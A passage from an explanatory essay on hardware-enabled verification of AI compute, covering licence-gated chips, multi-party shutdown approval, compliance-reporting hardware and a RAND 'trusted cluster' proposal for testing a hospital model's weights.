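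Some designs would also enforce the rules. A chip could slow down unless it regularly received a licence confirming that its owner was complying. That would deal with hidden data centres, but a rival that controlled the licences could disable a country's AI systems in a crisis. RAND suggests requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a milder agreement, in which the hardware only reports whether a state is complying and other states decide how to respond. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), another survey of these mechanisms, covers only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which may be the hardest to overcome.

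These studies mostly concern thousands of chips working for months, whereas the hospital model needs two chips. Of RAND's ideas, the *trusted cluster* would suit the hospitals best. The verifier supplies and secures a small group of computers, while the operator controls the room around them and limits what information can leave. The hospital company could bring its weights to such a room for replay and testing without letting the government keep a copy. The government would know that the test computers had not been tampered with, and the company could watch everything that left the room.
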